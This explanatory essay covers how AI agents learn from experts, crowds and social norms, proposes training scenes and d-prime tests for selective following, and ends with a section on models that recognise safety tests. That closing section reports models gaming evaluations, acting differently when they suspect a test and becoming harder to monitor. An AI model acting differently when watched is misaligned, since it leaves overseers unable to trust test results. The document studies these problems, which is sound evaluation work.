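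Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, in a three-dimensional landscape with hills and obstacles (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*). With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in 12. A scripted expert knew the order, but the researchers hid the expert for part of each round, a technique they call expert dropout. An agent trained without dropout could follow the expert but failed once the expert left, while an agent trained with dropout remembered the route and continued alone. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues published a shorter version in 2023 as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*.

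To distinguish following from learning, the team compared the agent's scores when the expert was present throughout, for the first half only, and not at all:

transmission = ½ × (score with expert − score alone) / expert's score + ½ × (score with expert for half − score alone) / expert's score

Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that only follows might score 20 when the expert is present throughout, 10 when the expert is present for half the time and 0 alone, which gives 0.75. An agent that also remembers what the expert did scores 20, 20 and 0 in the same three conditions, which gives 1. An agent that ignores the expert gets 0.

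In a small, flat world, the agent's transmission rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow and then towards 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to test possible orders itself and no longer needed the expert. When the researchers kept making the world harder, the agent kept using the expert. So an agent can stop depending on an expert either because the expert is often absent or because the task has become easy enough to do alone.

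### Following a bad guide

The same agent had a serious fault, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* by pairing it with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent could observe its own reward, so it had all the information it needed to stop following. It followed anyway, and the repeated penalties left it with a lower score than it would have got by standing still.

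Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. A system learns from correct feedback and performs well in training, then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Here, the partner was always right during training, so "follow your partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" earned the same reward, and the agent could learn either.

Bhoopchand and colleagues found that their agent repeated a wrong route even after the guide had gone. But it could work out and remember the right route when up to 30% of the guide's movements were random. Random errors partly cancel out, but the agent can't distinguish a guide that is consistently wrong from one that is consistently right.

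Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments suggests a remedy. An agent collected apples in a world with monsters and could pick up shields to protect itself. When it trained in rounds of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, and it learned to keep collecting shields even after it had destroyed every monster. Agents that trained in rounds of 100 steps spent some time without monsters and learned to switch to apples. Similarly, an agent probably has to meet bad guides in training to learn to stop following them. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a mixture of good experts, erratic ones and ones that pursue other goals. Ndousse and colleagues also left experts with different goals for later work.

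Bad guides in these simulations are easy to detect because each wrong sphere brings an immediate penalty. But a robot that follows a mistaken crowd out of a building may never find out that there was no fire, so it has to judge the crowd before following it, from signs such as what each person could see.

### Learning from other agents' penalties

An agent can also learn from what a group punishes. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave each agent a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish another agent's behaviour. Every agent saw all the punishments and trained its own classifier on them. An agent earned a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier gave at least a 50% chance of disapproval, and lost twice that amount for punishing anything else.

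In one of Vinitsky and colleagues' two games, agents grew red, green and blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. The group therefore did best by planting a single colour, but half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. Groups with the classifier usually settled on one colour and punished agents that planted another or planted nothing. They ate more as a result, even after the researchers subtracted the losses from the punishments.

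Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. A few early punishments that happened to favour blue trained the classifiers to favour it, and the agents' next punishments strengthened the pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. A newcomer to such a group could correctly infer that it has a rule, but the rule would not be evidence of what anyone wants.

The method depends on some choices that would matter more outside a game. The classifier counted it as approval whenever an agent could have punished another and did not. Vinitsky and colleagues compare punishment to honking a horn, and by that analogy a driver who doesn't honk would count as approving of how the nearby cars are driving. But people often stay silent because they are busy, polite or looking the other way. Agents also sometimes attacked each other only to get a berry, as drivers sometimes honk to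 warn rather than rebuke. The meaning of silence varies between places too. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes "metanorms", informal rules about how to punish a breach, and these differ substantially between societies. A car that learned from honking in one city might therefore misread silence in another.

The classifiers also had to stop learning after a certain point. When Vinitsky and colleagues let them continue, the group's rewards rose early and then fell, possibly because once nobody broke the rule, the classifiers had no more punishments to learn from and forgot it. The agents in the simulated restaurant dropped their tipping rule in much the same way.

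These agents began with no knowledge of human customs. The language models in the 2026 NormGym experiments had been trained on text about thousands of customs, yet they learned little from penalties that other agents received. Vinitsky's agents did learn from such penalties, because their training included predicting them. A similar prediction task might help language models, as it helped Ndousse and colleagues' novices learn from experts.

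### Do arbitrary rules help?

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to include rules that have no purpose in an AI's training. In the study, agents gathered berries, some of which were poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so an agent had trouble connecting its illness with the berry it had eaten. A taboo solved this problem because other agents punished the eater at once.

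Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and to comply, and the group did better in the middle stages of learning. This is probably because agents see more violations and punishments with two taboos, which gives them more chances to learn that breaking a taboo gets them punished. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), the published version, concludes that rules like the harmless-berry taboo can improve a group's ability to enforce the rules that matter.

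This suggests training an AI on many invented rules, such as NormGym's zigzag queues, so that it learns how to find out what a place requires. But the harmless berry really was taboo in the simulation, because the other agents punished anyone who ate it, so the result does not support having an AI infer rules that nobody holds, as the three-year-olds did. An AI also needs to learn to follow a pointless rule without punishing people who break it.

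### A theory of appropriateness

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), which several of the same researchers helped write, develops these ideas into a general account of how AI should behave among people. It starts from a political question, "how can we live together?" Much AI research tries to align a system with the goals of the person it works for. Leibo and colleagues think this is a poor model for a society, because people's goals conflict and discussion cannot make them agree. People still live together because they share ways of preventing and settling conflicts. One of these is a sense of what is appropriate, which differs between a comedy club and a kindergarten.

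They define a behaviour as a norm when a conventional pattern of sanctions among strangers encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent. Norms can be explicit, such as laws, or implicit, such as how close to stand to someone, which nobody can state exactly. This definition rests on what people visibly approve and disapprove of, which a machine can observe more easily than the mutual expectations in Bicchieri's definition.

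Leibo and colleagues also suggest that people mostly decide what to do by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. Someone in a familiar situation does what usually comes next. In their view, this makes language models well suited to learning what is appropriate. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones. In 2016 researchers thought this distinction would be hard to program, but a language model can be told to behave like a human janitor.

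The theory explains well why a robot should return its tray in one cafeteria and leave it on the table in another, but it handles bad customs less well. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. In the accounts department where everyone shares the manager's password, for example, staff would visibly disapprove of an agent that refused to use it. The agent would need to consider the wider company and the law, which have their own sanctions, and the definition does not make clear which group's disapproval should count when they conflict.

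*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, a 2023 article, points out that a robot trained on texts such as children's stories may learn norms that people have since abandoned, and then help to keep them alive. Leibo and colleagues expect norms to change, but a model trained on ten years of text will have had far more examples of the old custom than of the new one.

Emergencies are even harder, because a group of calm strangers will usually stay seated even when the room is filling with smoke. An AI that completed this pattern would also do nothing. An AI can use appropriateness to judge how people expect it to behave, but it needs other evidence to find out whether there is a fire.

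### Making language models harder to sway

Researchers have also tried to reduce conformity directly. The simplest method is to change the prompt. Soffer and colleagues asked models to explain their reasoning first, and Weng and colleagues reported less conformity when the prompt gave a model a more independent character or told it to check its answer again.

Prompts like these can also make a model ignore good advice, as did most of the methods Hussain and Nielbo tried. Consider again a model that gets 75 of 100 exam questions right alone and is as open to its peers as the models they tested. If the group is right 70% of the time, regardless of the model's own answer, listening to it raises the model's score by about 5 points. A prompt that makes the model switch to the group's answer half as often, whether that answer is right or wrong, reduces the gain to about 2.5 points. If the group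 is right only 40% of the time, listening lowers the score by about 5 points, and the same prompt halves that loss. Whether the prompt helps or harms depends on the group, because it doesn't make the model better at telling good groups from bad ones.

Further training can do better if it includes both cases where the model should change its answer and cases where it shouldn't. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal trained models on dialogues in which another speaker tried to change their answer, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Models trained only to resist persuasion or only to accept it did badly in cases that called for the opposite. Training on both gave the best overall results. It also made the models better partners in debates, where the stronger of two models more reliably improved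 the weaker one's performance.

A model can assess the arguments in those dialogues on their merits. People hurrying out of a corridor give no argument, so an AI has to judge from the scene whether they are likely to be right.

### A proposed training mixture

The experiments above suggest a way to train selective following, which means following a group only when its behaviour is good evidence. The method below is a proposal, and no one has shown that it works.

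The main idea is to train the AI on matched scenes in which the group does the same thing each time but for different reasons. Suppose eight people leave a hospital corridor through a side door marked "Emergency exit only", and a delivery robot must decide what to do.

| The group is | What the robot could find out | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | All eight had a clear view of smoke at the far end | Leave by a clear route and report the smoke |
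| Copying | Only the first could see the far end, and she was answering her phone | Slow down, then look or ask |
| Mistaken | All eight saw steam, and the robot's smoke sensor is clear and reliable | Stay, tell staff what the sensor shows and keep the exit free |
| On its own errand | A guide has had the door unlocked for a tour group | Carry on and give them room |
| Breaking a known rule | The door is a short cut to the car park | Decline to follow and use the usual exit |

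An agent that only counted people would respond the same way to all five. To earn a high reward, an agent has to notice where people are standing, whether they can see one another and what its own sensors detect. The designers should also vary the details that don't matter. If every copying group had eight members and every informed group had three, the agent might learn to distrust large groups.

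Some scenes should contain no group, because Ndousse and colleagues' agent kept its own skills by spending most of its later training alone. In others, the group should leave halfway through, as in expert dropout, so that the robot has to decide how long to keep avoiding the corridor.

Designers should choose the rewards as carefully as the scenes. If the agent were rewarded only for following and staying, it would never learn to slow down or ask. If asking carried no penalty, it would ask about everything. Suppose the agent loses 20 points for missing a real danger, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for asking, and that asking always gets a correct answer in time. If the agent thinks the probability of danger is p, its expected loss is 20 × p for staying, 1 − p for leaving and 0.2 for asking. Asking is best when p is between 1% and 80%. If the penalty for asking were a full point, asking would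 never be best. Designers should therefore base the penalty on how much a question actually delays the robot and bothers the staff.

The reward should also reflect what the agent could have known. A robot without a smoke sensor that leaves with the eight mistaken people has acted sensibly, even though there was no fire. If a trainer punishes it heavily every time it leaves in such a scene, but seldom shows it real fires, it will learn to stay put.

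If the five kinds of scene are equally common in training, a fifth of them contain a real danger, and the agent will learn to expect danger that often, which may be far too often. With a prior of 20%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 makes a danger 69% likely. If people use that door 1,000 times for every real fire, the same evidence makes a fire only about 1% likely. Designers could vary the proportion of real dangers between sets of scenes and tell the agent the proportion for each set, so that it learns to use the figure it is given instead of memorising one.

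Simulated crowds are another weakness. Their members copy, hesitate and make mistakes only in ways a programmer thought of, so an agent could learn patterns in the simulation instead of how people behave. Recordings of real crowds would help, including false alarms such as the one at Oxford Circus, though researchers seldom know for certain what each person in a recording saw.

### A visitor among residents

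An agent that does well in its training scenes may only have memorised them, so a test needs groups it has never met. Melting Pot, a set of games that Leibo and other researchers presented in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), provides such groups. Developers train their agents in a game, and the test then mixes them with a background population that took no part in the training and has its own habits. If the tested agents are in the minority, they are visitors among residents. The tested agents' score is their average reward.

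In one test of Vinitsky's berry game, which is part of Melting Pot, visitors join a population that prefers green berries. A visitor that prefers red would probably still do best to help plant green, because a field of one colour grows faster. Nobody tells the visitor which colour the residents prefer, so it can learn this only by watching them.

Melting Pot is a good test of whether an agent can adapt to strangers, but a high score doesn't show why the agent adapted. Where the residents' habits are useful, a visitor that copied everything would do as well as one that understood the reasons for them. The agent that followed the anti-expert would have passed any test in which the guide was right. To distinguish copying from understanding, the test would need a second population that looks much the same but has a pointless or mistaken habit.

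### Why one following rate is not enough

A test of selective following should use pairs of scenes, one where the group is informed and one where its members copied someone who knew nothing. An AI that follows 90% of the informed groups but also 80% of the copying groups shows little selectivity. If it followed only 20% of the copying groups, the 90% would be much stronger evidence that it can tell the two apart.

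Psychologists measure such differences with d-prime, which comes from research on how well people detect faint signals. It is

d-prime = z(rate of following informed groups) − z(rate of following copying groups)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The values needed here are z(90%) = 1.28, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(20%) = −0.84. An AI that can't tell the two kinds of group apart has a d-prime of 0.

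| Follows informed groups | Follows copying groups | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 20% | 2.1 |

The AIs in the top three rows are equally poor at telling good evidence from bad, and differ only in how willing they are to follow anyone. A test that used only copying groups would rank the third AI as the best of the four. Conformity experiments that use only wrong majorities have the same flaw.

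D-prime can also be calculated roughly for the small models that Qu and colleagues tested with both correct and incorrect groups. Qwen2.5-7B has a d-prime of 0.4. Gemma-2-9B has a d-prime of −0.7 because it followed correct groups less often than incorrect ones, though the questions with correct groups were probably harder.

A reliable estimate of d-prime requires many scenes. With 100 informed groups and 100 copying groups, an estimate of 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the AI might be unable to tell the two kinds apart at all. With 1,000 of each, the margin falls to about 0.14.

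A lower rate of following groups that copied one person is not always better, because that person may have known something. A good AI would follow ten copiers about as often as a single person with the same view, and ten independent people more often than either. Testers can check this by adding scenes with one person. They should also record slowing down and asking as separate responses. Otherwise, an AI that slowed down for every group would look either timid or reckless, depending on how slowing down was counted.

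### What to vary

One pair of scenes shows little about how an AI would behave in other scenes, so at least five features are worth changing, first one at a time and then in combination.

| Feature | An example of the change | How a good AI's response should change |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | One, three or ten people | Follow more as independent people join, but hardly more as copiers do |
| Independence | People can or can't see those ahead | Give less weight to agreement when they can |
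| Cost of acting | People step aside, or wade through cold water | Give more weight to the action that costs them more |
| Stakes | A miss means a delay, or an injury | Take precautions at a lower probability of danger |
| Conflict with instructions | No instruction, a general one, or an explicit ban | Require much stronger evidence, and ask where there is time |

An action's difficulty for people and its potential harm to the AI need separate tests. If people wade through water even though it is hard for them, their choice is strong evidence of danger. But if the water would destroy a robot, the robot should look for another way to respond to that danger. The stakes and the evidence also need separate tests. An AI that slows down more readily near a school may have correctly lowered its threshold for acting without judging a hazard to be more likely there.

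Three group sizes, three levels of instruction and two settings for each of the other three features make 72 combinations. At 100 scenes each, a full test takes 7,200 runs. That many runs would be impossible in a real hospital but easy in a simulator, so testers might run everything in simulation and repeat a few of the most informative pairs with people in a real building. They should also keep some kinds of location out of training altogether. If an AI trained in hospitals can tell good evidence from bad equally well on a railway platform, it has probably learned something general.

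### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that the eight people in the corridor are part of a test. American models often recognise tests, and Chinese models rose within months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). One Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Testers may not always be able to rely on such remarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

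A model's belief about the purpose of a test may matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

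A model that sees a crowd leave a building could easily guess the wrong purpose for the test. It may refuse to follow anyone if it guesses conformity, or leave with everyone if it guesses fire safety. Pairing a scene of an informed group with one of a copying group offers some protection, because a wrong guess should affect the model's behavior in both. Suppose a model would normally follow 90% of informed groups and 20% of copying ones, but a wrong guess lowers those rates to 68% and 5%. Its d-prime, which measures how well it distinguishes the two kinds of group, is still 2.1, but its following rates no longer predict what it would do in a real building.

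The protection fails if the scenes reveal the answer. A description that mentions, for no apparent reason, that seven of the eight people "could not see the far end" practically gives away that the model should not follow them. The model would then score well without being able to notice that fact on its own. Testers can hide the important detail among many others, or show the scene on video and leave the model to work out who could see what.

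The best check is to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A company that runs robots or driverless cars has records of what its machines did when the people around them stopped, turned back or left. If staff later establish why the people acted, the company can calculate the same two following rates from these records as from its staged tests.
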